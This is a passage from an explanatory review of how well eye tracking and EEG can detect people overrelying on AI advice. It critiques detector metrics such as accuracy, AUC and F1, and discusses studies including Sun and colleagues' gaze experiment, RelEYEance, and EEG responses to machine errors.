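A detector's accuracy means little without the base rate, which is how often the positive case occurs. Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong outputs and accept 20 of them. A detector that flags 14 of the 20 acceptances and 24 of the 80 rejections has a sensitivity of 14/20 = 70%, a specificity of 56/80 = 70%, and an accuracy of 70%. A detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 80%, because 80 of the 100 cases were rejections, but its sensitivity is zero.

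Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where the researcher sets the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold detects more acceptances but also causes more false alarms. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, because it measures the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

For example, suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three AI errors that people accepted, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that they rejected. Pairing each accepted error with each rejected one gives six pairs. The accepted error has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If all five errors had the same score, each pair would count as half a success and the AUC would be 0.5. AUC doesn't measure what share of the detector's alarms would be false in a workplace, which also depends on how often people there overrely on the AI.

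Accuracy alone can understate a decline in a detector's performance, because AUC can fall much further. The detector in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used facial images and skin conductance to predict whether people trusted health recommendations. In one time window, its accuracy was 0.83 and its AUC was 0.87. In another, its accuracy was 0.75 and its AUC was 0.66.

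### Eye tracking with right and wrong advice

An experiment in *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why the base rate matters. The 54 participants each read 12 claims with supporting evidence and judged whether each was true. Four claims came without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers created the incorrect advice by reversing the recommendation while keeping the length and format similar.

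An eye tracker recorded fixations, saccades and pupil size on different parts of the screen. Sun and colleagues then trained seven types of classifier to predict whether each decision was correct, using leave-one-person-out testing. When trained on all the trials together, five of the seven were 79% accurate from eye tracking alone. Sun and colleagues concluded that eye tracking was a relatively reliable predictor of whether decisions were correct.

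But participants were right 78% of the time without AI, 77% with correct advice and 82% with incorrect advice, an average of 79%. Predicting "correct" every time, without the gaze data, would have been as accurate as those five classifiers. The AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, so the classifiers distinguished correct from incorrect decisions little better than guessing, if at all.

The researchers also reported an F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are right:

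F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The five classifiers all had an F1 score of 0.88, about what a classifier would get by always predicting "correct". With correct decisions as the positive cases, and 79 of 100 decisions correct, that classifier would have 79 true positives, 21 false positives and no false negatives. Its F1 score would be 158 ÷ 179, or 0.88. The five classifiers may therefore have predicted "correct" almost every time.

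The trials with incorrect advice directly test overreliance detection, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who answered wrongly gave the same answer as the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which also used a two-option task, counts harmful reliance in the same way. On these trials, the most accurate classifier using gaze alone reached an accuracy of 0.83, but its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The other gaze classifiers had higher AUCs, up to 0.61.

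These AUCs are also imprecise. Participants made 216 decisions with incorrect advice, and their error rate of 18% means they accepted it about 39 times, including any trials later excluded for poor gaze data. With so few acceptances, a standard formula gives an AUC of 0.61 a margin of error of about ±0.10. The true margin is probably wider, because each person contributed several decisions. Since 0.61 was also the best of seven results, the data are compatible with either no ability to detect overreliance or a modest one.

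The experiment produced little overreliance. People were right slightly more often with incorrect advice than without any AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. In many of the 39 cases where people accepted incorrect advice, they would therefore probably have made the same mistake on their own. Correct advice didn't raise accuracy, so participants seem to have decided mainly from the evidence. The results don't support the claim that gaze predicts overreliance, but it might still do so in tasks where wrong advice often misleads people.

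Sun and colleagues also tried to predict correct decisions from a questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand about their background, experience with AI and general readiness to trust technology. Across all trials, this gave AUCs of 0.58 to 0.64, about as good as gaze. A person's questionnaire answers are the same for all their decisions, so they can only help predict who tends to be right. Combining the answers with gaze gave AUCs of 0.49 to 0.66.

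The experiment did show that advice changes how people look at a screen. With correct advice, participants made fewer fixations and saccades on the evidence than they did without AI, and they reported less mental effort. With incorrect advice, they examined the evidence more than with correct advice and took longest to turn to the rating questions. Their confidence rose about equally with both kinds of advice, from 5.2 out of 7 without AI to 5.9 with correct advice and 5.8 with incorrect. On average, their eye movements reflected the quality of the advice better than their confidence did.

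The relationship between gaze and mental state also seemed to depend on the advice. When Sun and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each condition to predict whether people would report high or low mental effort, the AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 without AI, but only from 0.52 to 0.60 with correct advice. The most useful features changed as well. This suggests that a detector trained in one condition may not work reliably in another, although the researchers didn't test this directly. Differences in accuracy are weaker evidence. Correct decisions seemed easiest to predict when the advice was incorrect, but people were also right most often in those trials.

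Sun and colleagues recommend building information about the AI into the detector, including whether its advice is correct. In a workplace, nobody knows this when the reviewer decides, and anyone who did could correct the advice. Such information also didn't help much in the experiment, where classifiers chosen using each trial's known condition predicted correct decisions from gaze with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.60.

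### Checking a claimed detection rate

A sensor is worth adding only if it improves on what the computer already records, such as response time and the use of mouse and keyboard. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, time spent was a better marker of repaired errors than gaze. The odds ratio for time was 5.32 (1 means no association). For fixation rate it was 1.67, with an interval from 0.87 to 3.22, so the true value could easily be 1. But the comparison favors time, because people who found an error then needed time to repair it. A fairer baseline would use only the time before they first noticed a problem.

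Pooling fixation data across people can also mislead. Across all participants, fixation rates were lower on tasks where people repaired the error. But among the 16 people who repaired one hidden error and missed another, the rate was higher on the task where they repaired the error. A detector trained on the pooled data could have learned the opposite of the pattern in that group.

Interaction logs may also contain useful signs of overreliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and logged how 77 people used the answers. In a trip-planning task, patterns linked to high overreliance typically included five or six copy-and-paste actions within a minute, often of whole paragraphs. Patterns linked to low overreliance included one to three, sometimes followed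 by edits to the pasted text.

These questions help to judge any claimed detection rate:

- Did the label record trust, the machine's reliability, acceptance of any output, or acceptance of wrong output?
- How accurate would the same prediction for every case have been?
- What were the AUC, sensitivity and specificity on wrong outputs alone?
- Did the researchers test the detector on new people or, if it needs personal calibration, on later days?
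- Did they choose the features, classifier and threshold without using the test data?
- Did the time window end before the decision, and could drift during the session explain the result?
- How many people took part, how many wrong outputs did they accept, and how many recordings did the researchers discard?
- On the same decisions, did the sensor improve on response time, interaction logs and a short rating?

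## Eye tracking: where people look when they rely on a machine

An eye tracker can show that a reviewer approved a figure without ever looking at the table it came from. Researchers have more often used eye trackers to estimate trust, assuming that people look less at a machine they trust. That assumption has some support in tasks where people monitor a machine, but it works badly when the machine gives advice, because people have to look at advice to follow it.

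### From eye movements to measures

A basic desktop tracker estimates where the eyes point 60 times a second, and a better one 250 times. Software then groups estimates that stay close together into fixations. Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as the assistant's answer and the document it summarises, and assign each fixation to an area.

The most common measure is share of gaze, which is the time a person spends fixating one area divided by the time they spend fixating all areas in the task. If a reviewer looks at code for 12 seconds, the assistant's explanation for 3 and the test results for 5, the explanation's share is 3/20, or 15%. Researchers also count revisits, which are returns to an area after looking elsewhere, and measure how long a person takes to first look at an area.

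These measures leave out the order in which people look at things. Gaze entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable eye movements are, captures some of it. Researchers use two versions:

- Stationary entropy = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*)
- Transition entropy = −Σ *p*(*i*) Σ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of fixations in area *i*, and *p*(*j*|*i*) is the chance that someone leaving area *i* goes next to area *j*. Suppose one reviewer always moves from the code to the explanation, then to the tests, then back to the code, while another moves from each area to either of the other two equally often. Both divide their fixations equally among the three areas, so both have a stationary entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But the first reviewer's transition entropy is 0, because each move is certain, and the second's is 1 bit. Neither measure shows who checked more carefully.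 A fixed cycle could be a methodical routine or an unthinking habit.

### Do people look less at a machine they trust?

The usual argument is that monitoring takes effort, so people save it for machines they doubt. Kohn and colleagues explain that more frequent looks at the area showing the machine's process or results are therefore taken as a sign of lower trust. They add that a glance is informative only when trust matters at that moment.

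In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (2016), an influential early test by Hergeth and colleagues, 35 people in a driving simulator did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust tended to check on the automation less often, and people whose trust rose during the session tended to check less as it went on. *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (2021), by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, found a similar pattern among 48 drivers in a simulator who could watch videos. Drivers classed as high-trust by a questionnaire paid more attention to things unrelated to driving than low-trust drivers did. They also had a lower mental workload, so they may have looked at the videos more partly because they had attention to spare.

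The link between trust and gaze seems to depend on what kind of trust the questionnaire measures. Researchers often separate performance-based trust (the belief that the machine does its job well), process-based trust (which concerns how the machine works) and purpose-based trust (which concerns what its designers intended). *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments by researchers at NASA and Old Dominion University. People with more performance-based trust looked less often at a monitoring task that automation was helping them with. The other two kinds of trust showed no such correlation. Adding all three into one questionnaire score could therefore hide a real link with gaze, and a gaze measure that tracks performance-based trust would not show whether people understand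 the machine.

In a later, longer experiment, *Automation to autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), 75 people kept a moving target under control while watching a set of instruments over three sessions. A signalling system that was 70% reliable helped them with the instruments. Over time, performance-based trust rose and people looked at the instruments less. The researchers suggest that repeated exposure can help people calibrate their trust to what the system can do.

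But the same results would fit growing complacency, since the system was still wrong 30% of the time when people were looking at it least. They would also fit practice, because someone who has learned to read an instrument quickly needs fewer glances. Trust and gaze both changed over the sessions, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. To show that people were looking too little, researchers would need to calculate how much looking the task required, as in the normative models used to define complacency.

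Gaze entropy has a similar problem. *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from an earlier study by Sato's group, in which people worked on a NASA simulation of cockpit tasks. People with more performance-based trust moved their eyes less predictably, and again the other two kinds of trust showed no link. But *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024) found that both kinds of entropy fell when the target-tracking task in such a simulation needed more continuous attention. A drop in entropy could therefore mean either that someone trusts the machine less or that another task has become harder. Kohn and colleagues also report that earlier attempts to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements were inconsistent.

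Difficulty also affected revisits in a cooperative game. In *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* (Ries, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025), people played Overcooked AI, in which a person and an AI agent prepare meals in a shared kitchen. The agent was clumsy, rigid or adaptive. People who trusted their agent more looked at it less, whichever agent they had. But people looked back at the agent more often in more complex kitchens, where they had more reason to keep track of it. A detector that treated every increase in revisits as a loss of trust would make mistakes whenever the work became more complicated.

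At least one driving study appears to have found the opposite relationship. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 people used a simulated car that drove itself in some conditions and handed control back in others. People with higher trust looked at the displays inside the car more often and for longer, and they turned to the tablet sooner. This contradicts the earlier studies only if a display counts as "the machine". A driver looking at a tablet isn't watching the road, where a mistake by the car would show. Both sets of results may therefore reflect the same behaviour, measured with different areas of interest.

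Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tried to recognise miscalibrated trust from gaze. They had people supervise a map of moving targets and accept or reject alerts from an automated agent. They then trained a classifier to distinguish overtrust, undertrust and calibrated trust, and reported that it performed effectively. However, the data came from only ten people, who each judged 120 alerts and rated their trust after every six, giving about 200 ratings in total. The researchers estimated trust between ratings with a mathematical model of how trust changes, so they trained the classifier partly on estimates.

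The experimenters also told participants before each session how reliable the agent would be. Users of workplace assistants seldom know how reliable the assistant is for a given kind of output.

These studies mostly support the idea that people look less at a machine they are monitoring when they have more performance-based trust in it. The link is probably modest, since Patton's average correlation of −0.31 would account for only about 10% of the variation. It also doesn't establish overreliance, because a person can trust a machine, look at it rarely and still catch its mistakes.

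### Gaze on advice

People usually have to look at a machine's suggestion to follow it. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, therefore predicted that people would look longer at suggestions they relied on. They also based this prediction on research showing that people choosing between pictures or products tend to look longer at the option they end up choosing.

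In each of ten trials, participants saw an image of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and had to fill in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or below. Once they had filled in four squares, an AI suggestion appeared in a second grid. One group's AI was always right. Another group's made one small mistake in four of the ten trials. The third group's AI made serious mistakes in every trial and got about half the squares wrong on average. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

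The researchers recruited 42 people and analysed 347 trials from 35 of them. They excluded two people who left the room during the experiment and five who moved so much that the tracker lost their eyes too often. Those five were one in eight of the people who stayed, even though the experimenter had asked everyone to sit still in a chair without wheels.

Cao and Huang's abstract describes "a strong positive correlation" between the share of gaze on the suggestion and agreement with it. The correlation was 0.19 for both the top and bottom views, so gaze accounted for less than 4% of the variation in agreement. The statistical test also treated trials as independent, although each person contributed about five to each correlation, so the result looks more certain than it is. Gaze correlated somewhat more strongly with how much people said they had relied on the AI (0.30 and 0.37).

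Gaze and agreement also changed under different conditions. Agreement fell from 0.98 with the perfect AI to 0.90 with the slightly flawed one and 0.55 with the poor one, while the share of gaze on the suggestion did not differ significantly among the three. Task difficulty affected gaze instead. People spent 17% of their gaze time on the suggestion for the bottom view and 13% for the top view, with no significant overall difference in agreement.

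The fall in agreement is weaker evidence about reliance than it appears. Cao and Huang measured agreement as the share of the 16 squares that matched the AI's. Someone who ignored the perfect AI and solved the puzzle alone would still have scored 1.00, and someone who did the same with the poor AI would have scored about 0.49. The average of 0.55 with the poor AI is therefore close to what people would score if they ignored it, and the average of 0.98 with the perfect AI could come from copying, working alone or any mix of the two.

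People's own reports are more informative. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their reliance at 4.7 with the perfect AI and 2.5 with the poor one. So people seem to have relied less on bad suggestions while looking at them for about as long. In the second half of the time after a suggestion appeared, the shares of gaze on the suggestion were 18% and 14%. With 14 people in one group and 11 in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Even so, it rules out gaze on the suggestion as a substitute for measuring what people do with it.

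One explanation is that people used suggestions they didn't accept. Some participants with the poor AI used its suggestion only to work out which way round the structure should go, then filled in the squares themselves. They looked at the suggestion carefully but disagreed with most of it.

### Predicting reliance before the decision

*Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance* (Cao, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reused the same recordings to test whether a model could predict, partway through a trial, a person's final agreement with the AI. The model combined gaze with other information, such as task difficulty and the person's familiarity with AI.

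They scored the predictions by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual agreement. Halfway through a trial, the error was 0.036 on new trials from people in the training data and 0.031 on 90 trials from nine new people. For the new people, the predictions were typically off by about 0.18, or nearly three of the 16 squares. The error hardly changed by the end of the trial, so waiting for more data brought little benefit.

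The averages and standard deviations that Cao and Huang published for each group allow a rough comparison of the model's error, 0.031, with that of simpler predictions. Predicting the overall average every time would give an error of about 0.058, so the model improved on that. But predicting each group's average, which requires knowing only the quality of the AI the person worked with, would give an error of about 0.023, lower than the model's. The model's true error may also be slightly higher than 0.031, because the researchers selected its features using all the trials, including those they later used for testing.

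A computer can record the model's two strongest predictors of agreement without an eye tracker. At the halfway point, the strongest by far was how closely the person's own early answer already matched the AI's. The time taken so far came second, with faster trials ending in more agreement. Frequent shifts of gaze onto the suggestion also predicted agreement, but less strongly, and the model's other gaze features made no significant contribution.

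Cao and colleagues also predicted the final share of gaze on the suggestion, which they call gaze-based reliance, with much smaller errors of 0.002 to 0.003. The model used gaze from the first half of a trial to predict a measure based on gaze over the whole trial, so its input included some of the data used to calculate that measure.

The researchers describe several obstacles to using such a model at work. Nobody knows when a person is halfway through a task until the task is over. In the block puzzle, software could estimate progress from the number of squares filled in, but a medical diagnosis has no equivalent count. They add that their model predicts reliance but not whether that reliance is inappropriate, which depends on whether the AI was right. Someone may also look at a suggestion for a long time because they distrust it.

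### Gaze on the evidence

The monitoring studies and the advice studies conflict mostly because the machine's area of the screen contains different things in each. In a cockpit simulation, the instruments that the automation monitors are also the raw evidence of whether it has missed something, so looking at them is a way of checking it. In the block puzzle, the evidence was the image of the cubes, and the suggestion appeared in a separate grid. Looking at the suggestion could be part of either checking it or copying it.

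Gaze on the AI's output can be evidence for or against overreliance. In an invented example, four people review an AI summary of a contract, with the contract beside it on the screen.

| Reviewer | Time on summary | Time on contract | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | Compares the two, then approves |
| B | 20 seconds | 2 seconds | Reads the summary and approves it |
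| C | 3 seconds | 0 seconds | Approves at a glance |
| D | 3 seconds | 60 seconds | Ignores the summary and writes a new one |

Comparing reviewers A and C would suggest that people who rely on the AI look at its output less, while comparing B and D would suggest that they look at it more. Time spent on the contract distinguishes the two reviewers who checked from the two who didn't, but time spent on the summary can't distinguish A from B, or C from D.

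Gaze on independent evidence is a better candidate for detecting overreliance because it comes closer to verification. But the reviewer has to look at the right evidence. If the summary gets the notice period wrong, spending 40 seconds on the payment terms won't reveal the error. In an experiment with seeded errors, the researcher knows which clause matters and can draw an area of interest around it. At work, the software would have to link each statement in the summary to the passage it summarizes, and it might link a false statement to the wrong passage.

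Eye trackers also miss some verification. A lawyer who drafted the contract may spot the wrong notice period from memory, and another may check a printed copy. Either would look like reviewer C or B. A tracker on the screen is most useful when people must look at something else on the same screen to sensibly approve the output.

Some evidence suggests that gaze of this kind changes with reliance. Sun and colleagues' participants looked less at the evidence when they had correct advice, although their gaze barely predicted their mistakes. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, studied a case where the advice was wrong. People worked with a juice-mixing machine while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which overlay text and images on the wearer's view. A language model guided them in a chat window,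 and a PDF display also showed instructions. Rejc measured how long people looked at each.

In the second of the thesis's two experiments, 18 people did a series of tasks in which the AI made errors early on. Those who trusted the AI more also overrelied on it more, performed worse and verified less, as measured by their gaze. Trust fell after the early errors and then levelled off. It ended lower than in the first experiment, where the guidance was highly accurate.

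This is one of the few experiments to find that trust, verification gaze and overreliance on a language model are correlated. It had 18 participants, so the strength of the correlations is very uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.5, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.78. The correlations also compare people with one another, so they can't be used to identify when a particular person stops checking.

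### RelEYEance and the problem of labels

The most direct attempt to detect overreliance from gaze as it happens is RelEYEance, a model for people who monitor drones with the help of AI alarms. These operators have to respond quickly, but each alarm may be wrong, and checking it takes time. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines appropriate reliance as a suitable trade-off between deciding fast and verifying what the AI suggests.

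Wu and colleagues object to judging reliance only by the outcome of a task, because that overlooks whether the person verified an alarm properly. They recorded eye movements during an AI-assisted monitoring task and built a model from patterns related to verification. These patterns distinguished appropriate reliance from overreliance and underreliance, and were related to task performance.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested the model on people while they worked and found it could reliably detect both overreliance and underreliance. They suggest using it to decide when to show a warning. This goes further than Cao and colleagues' follow-up because the model detects inappropriate reliance and the researchers tested it during the task.

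The result proves less if the labels also came from the eye tracker. Suppose a researcher labels a response as overreliance whenever the operator looked at the drone for less than half a second before confirming the alarm. The model would then only have to recognise short glances, and the researcher would still need to show that short glances lead to mistakes.

The relationship Wu and colleagues found with task performance helps, because performance can be measured without the eye tracker. A stricter test would use the AI's false alarms. Suppose operators receive 200 of them, and for 80 the model signals overreliance before the operator responds. If operators confirm 40 of those 80 and 12 of the other 120, the rates are 50% and 10%, and the model has predicted mistakes that were defined without gaze data. If the rates are about equal, the model measures a way of looking that makes no difference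 to whether people catch the AI's errors.

Eye tracking would also need to be compared with response time. Someone who confirms an alarm within half a second can't have looked at the drone for long, and a timer can detect that without a camera. Wu and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can try such comparisons.

Gaze data may also be useful without any label for overreliance. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes a system that learns when to highlight a drone on the operator's screen, weighing the benefit of an alert against the disruption it causes. It was developed with simulated users, whose attention and knowledge of each drone's state changed as alarms appeared. Preliminary, qualitative results suggest that this approach could do better than fixed rules. The task is simpler than detecting overreliance because the system only has to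 estimate what the operator has not seen recently.

### Looking without seeing

Even perfect gaze data would not show whether a person took in what they looked at. In Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, some people opened every reading they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving car. After about half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

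Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the hazard. They saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. An attention monitor would have recorded them as attentive. Eye tracking could likewise record a code reviewer as attentive when they look straight at a line containing an error but expect the assistant to have got it right.

This limits how well a gaze detector can perform. A perfect one would identify every case in which someone failed to look at the necessary evidence. If opening a reading in the spacecraft simulation counts as looking at it, such a detector would have caught six of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, the six who had checked incompletely. That is a sensitivity of 55%. In Bahner and colleagues' earlier experiment, it would have caught about 80%, because about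 a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything. A real eye tracker would do worse, because it sometimes loses track of the eyes or assigns a fixation to the wrong area.

If the decisive evidence appears only on the screen, in print too small to read from the corner of the eye, a person who never looked at it can't have used it. Eye tracking is therefore fairly reliable for showing that a check did not happen, but much less reliable for showing that one did. This supports using gaze to catch approvals made without any look at the source, but not to certify that a review was thorough.

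Researchers have begun to ask whether more detailed gaze patterns can distinguish between different ways of missing something. Li, Li and Lyu (*Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, 2025) studied controllers who failed to detect warnings and sorted the failures by level of situation awareness, meaning how far a person has perceived what is happening, understood it and anticipated what comes next. Gaze patterns differed between the types of failure. Their best classifier distinguished four types of detection with 80% precision, so about one in five of its classifications was wrong.

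This is encouraging for detecting when people look at something without noticing it, but those controllers had a warning to notice. A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer has usually had no warning, and their eye movements may closely resemble those of someone who has correctly judged that the answer matches the evidence.

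## Brain recordings: EEG and blood-flow measures

A brain recording might show that a reviewer noticed a mistake, whereas an eye tracker can show only that they looked at it. When people see a machine make an error, the voltage at their scalp changes within a fraction of a second, and the change should be larger if they expected the machine to be right. Some researchers have tried to measure trust from this response, and others from the brain's continuous rhythms. Most of their studies predict trust, and only one, a drone surveillance experiment, looks closely at people who follow wrong advice.

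### Responses to a machine's mistakes

The idea comes from research on people's own mistakes. When someone presses the wrong key in a fast task, the voltage over the front of the head dips about 50 milliseconds later, a response called the error-related negativity. A rise called the error positivity follows at about 200 to 300 milliseconds and tends to be larger when the person is aware of the mistake. Similar responses can appear when people watch another person or a machine make an error. A later rise over the back of the head, the late positivity, resembles the brain's usual response to rare or surprising events.

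All of these are event-related potentials, which researchers obtain by averaging the EEG over many repetitions of an event, because a single response is too small to see among the brain's other activity. Averaging *n* responses divides the random noise by the square root of *n*. If the response to an error is 3 microvolts and the noise on a single trial is 12 microvolts, the noise in the average is still as large as the response after 16 errors (12 ÷ 4 = 3 microvolts) and falls to 1.5 microvolts after 64.

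An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would have to produce 320 outputs to supply 16 errors, and someone would have to know which outputs were wrong to average the recordings from the right moments. Researchers can therefore use event-related potentials to describe how a person reacts to an assistant's errors over a long session, but can learn little from them about a single approval.

In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) applied the method to trust by having people watch a simulated algorithm that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. The algorithm's errors produced a larger error positivity than its correct answers, as expected. The error positivity was also larger with the 90% algorithm and in people who trusted the algorithm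 more. Whether people were told that experts or novices had built the algorithm made no difference.

Stites and colleagues then ran their own version with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories. On each trial, participants saw an S or an H, followed by a simulated model's answer in yellow. If the letters differed, the model had made an error. Each person watched four blocks of 160 trials. The model was 90% accurate in two blocks and 60% accurate in the other two. In one block at each accuracy level, it did better with one of the letters. Half the participants knew about this bias in advance. After each block, all participants rated their trust in the model from 1 to 5.

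People trusted the 90% model more, but their brain responses only partly matched those in the earlier experiment. The model's errors produced no error-related negativity. They produced an error positivity of about the same size for both levels of accuracy. Only the late positivity depended on accuracy, and it was larger for errors by the 90% model. Both experiments therefore found a response that depended on what people had come to expect, but in different components. Knowing about the model's bias in advance changed neither the brain responses nor the trust ratings.

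Stites and colleagues also tested whether the size of each response correlated with people's trust. They ran twelve tests, one for each of the three components in each of the four blocks, and found one significant correlation. In the biased block with the 60% model, people with a smaller late positivity trusted the model more (a correlation of −0.49). The published p-value of 0.032 is corrected for four tests and matches a one-sided test, which counts only correlations in one direction. De Visser and colleagues had found that a larger response went with more trust, though in a different component, so there was no clear reason to expect only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06 with the same correction, or 0.19 corrected for all twelve tests. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is weak evidence that the late positivity tracks differences in trust between people.

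The blocks with the 90% model also contained only 16 errors each, compared with 64 in the others. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the trials on average because of blinks, movement and other noise. That left roughly 13 errors per person in the 90% blocks, which may be too few to measure anyone's response precisely.

The experiment couldn't test reliance, because participants only watched. The errors were also easy to notice. When asked whether the model's last answer had been right, participants answered correctly 93% to 97% of the time. People who overrely on an assistant often miss its errors, and an experiment with so few missed errors can't show what happens in the brain when they do.

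The late positivity might still show how reliable a person believes an assistant to be. An employer could occasionally insert an obvious error and measure how surprised the reviewer is. But the inserted errors would probably make the reviewer more careful, as an early wrong diagnosis did in Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft simulation.

### Frontal theta and a music recommender

To measure the brain's response to errors, researchers average recordings around a precise moment, which ordinary work with an assistant seldom provides. They can instead measure a brain rhythm over several seconds. One such rhythm is frontal theta, activity at four to eight cycles per second over the front of the head, near the midline. It grows stronger when people face conflicting information and have to think deliberately, so a reviewer who doubts an assistant might show more frontal theta than one who trusts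 it.

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, recorded EEG and pupil size in 30 people who used three simulated music recommenders. They excluded two people who scored low on a questionnaire about enjoying music and analysed data from the other 28. Before each song, the recommender predicted whether the person would like it. Participants had rated the songs about three months earlier, so the researchers knew whether each prediction was right. Each recommender made predictions for 60 songs, and the three were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. People rated each song from 1 to 9 after hearing ten seconds of it, and rated their trust in the recommender after every tenth song.

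From the first ten songs onwards, people trusted the more accurate recommenders more, but frontal theta did not follow the same order. It was strongest with the 50% recommender, slightly weaker with the 20% one and weakest with the 80% one. While the prediction was on the screen, theta power was about 11% higher with the 50% recommender than with the 80% one. The difference between the 50% and 20% recommenders was not significant. A detector based on theta could therefore have distinguished the most trusted recommender from the other two, but not shown which of those two people trusted more.

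A recommender that is right 20% of the time is still informative, because someone who reverses its predictions will be right 80% of the time. Participants seem to have learned this. In a learning model that Cheung and colleagues fitted to the song ratings, people came to expect a better song after the 20% recommender predicted that they would dislike it. The 50% recommender's predictions were uninformative. Frontal theta may therefore reflect how unpredictable a machine is, which usually but not always goes with distrust.

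Pupil size also seemed to reflect surprise. It did not differ between the recommenders while the prediction was on the screen. After the 80% recommender had predicted a dislike, pupils were wider during songs that people liked than during songs they disliked. The pattern was reversed with the 20% recommender, as it should be if people had learned to expect the opposite of its predictions.

People's ratings also moved towards the predictions, which is a form of reliance. A prediction of dislike lowered the ratings of songs people had liked by 0.78 points, and a prediction of liking raised the ratings of songs they had disliked by 0.55. Cheung and colleagues related brain activity to the ratings themselves, but not to how far a wrong prediction shifted them. They compared averages across conditions and did not try to predict anyone's trust on a single trial.

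In *Detecting Trust Calibration Traits in AI with EEG Signals for Speech Deception*, 50 people worked with an AI system to detect deceptive speech. Theta power and alpha power (about 8 to 13 cycles per second) both correlated negatively with the trust they reported. The theta result fits the low theta with the 80% recommender. But theta also rises when a task is hard, so a reviewer with low theta may trust the assistant or may have an easy document to check.

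### From early classifiers to continuous estimates

A classifier can combine many EEG features at once. Akash and colleagues trained personalised classifiers to distinguish a reliable machine from a faulty one. Their accuracy averaged 79% but ranged from 62% to 100% across individuals. The best set of features for each person contained only about four of the 149 available, and these varied greatly between people, so an employer could not assume that a classifier that worked for one reviewer would work for another.

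The personalised detectors were better at recognising distrust (83%) than trust (73%), and for one participant they recognised trust only 35% of the time. Akash and colleagues argued that missing some trust would do little harm, because a machine would use the sensor to increase people's trust. A sensor meant to catch overreliance has to recognise when trust is too high, so its accuracy on trust matters more.

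Choo and Nam (2022), in *Detecting Human Trust Calibration in Automation*, tackled the harder problem of detecting whether trust is calibrated. Thirteen people worked on a set of automated Air Force tasks. The researchers turned the EEG into images that preserved the timing, frequency and scalp position of the signals, then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to recognise pictures, to estimate levels of trust. According to *Trust Recognition in Human-Robot Cooperation Using EEG* (2024), a convolutional network by Choo and coauthors classified several levels of trust with 94.3% accuracy.

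Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers labelled the recordings and whether they tested the network on new people. Even an accurate estimate of trust would have to be compared with the machine's reliability to show whether a person trusts it too much or too little.

These classifiers treat each stretch of EEG separately, although a person's trust now depends partly on their trust a minute ago. Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, included this dependence in their model. Ten people supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. They could review its classifications and agree or disagree, and their pay depended partly on getting these decisions right. Every 30 seconds, they rated their trust in the system on a slider.

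The model reduces 372 EEG features (62 electrodes times six frequency bands) to a hidden state of two numbers, which it updates over time. In simplified form:

- state(*t* + 1) = *A* × state(*t*) + random change
- trust(*t*) = *h*(state(*t*))

The matrix *A* determines how much of the old state carries over, and *h* is a curve that the model learns from the slider ratings. New EEG data correct the estimate of the state at each step. If *A* carries over most of the old state, one odd stretch of EEG won't change the estimate of trust much.

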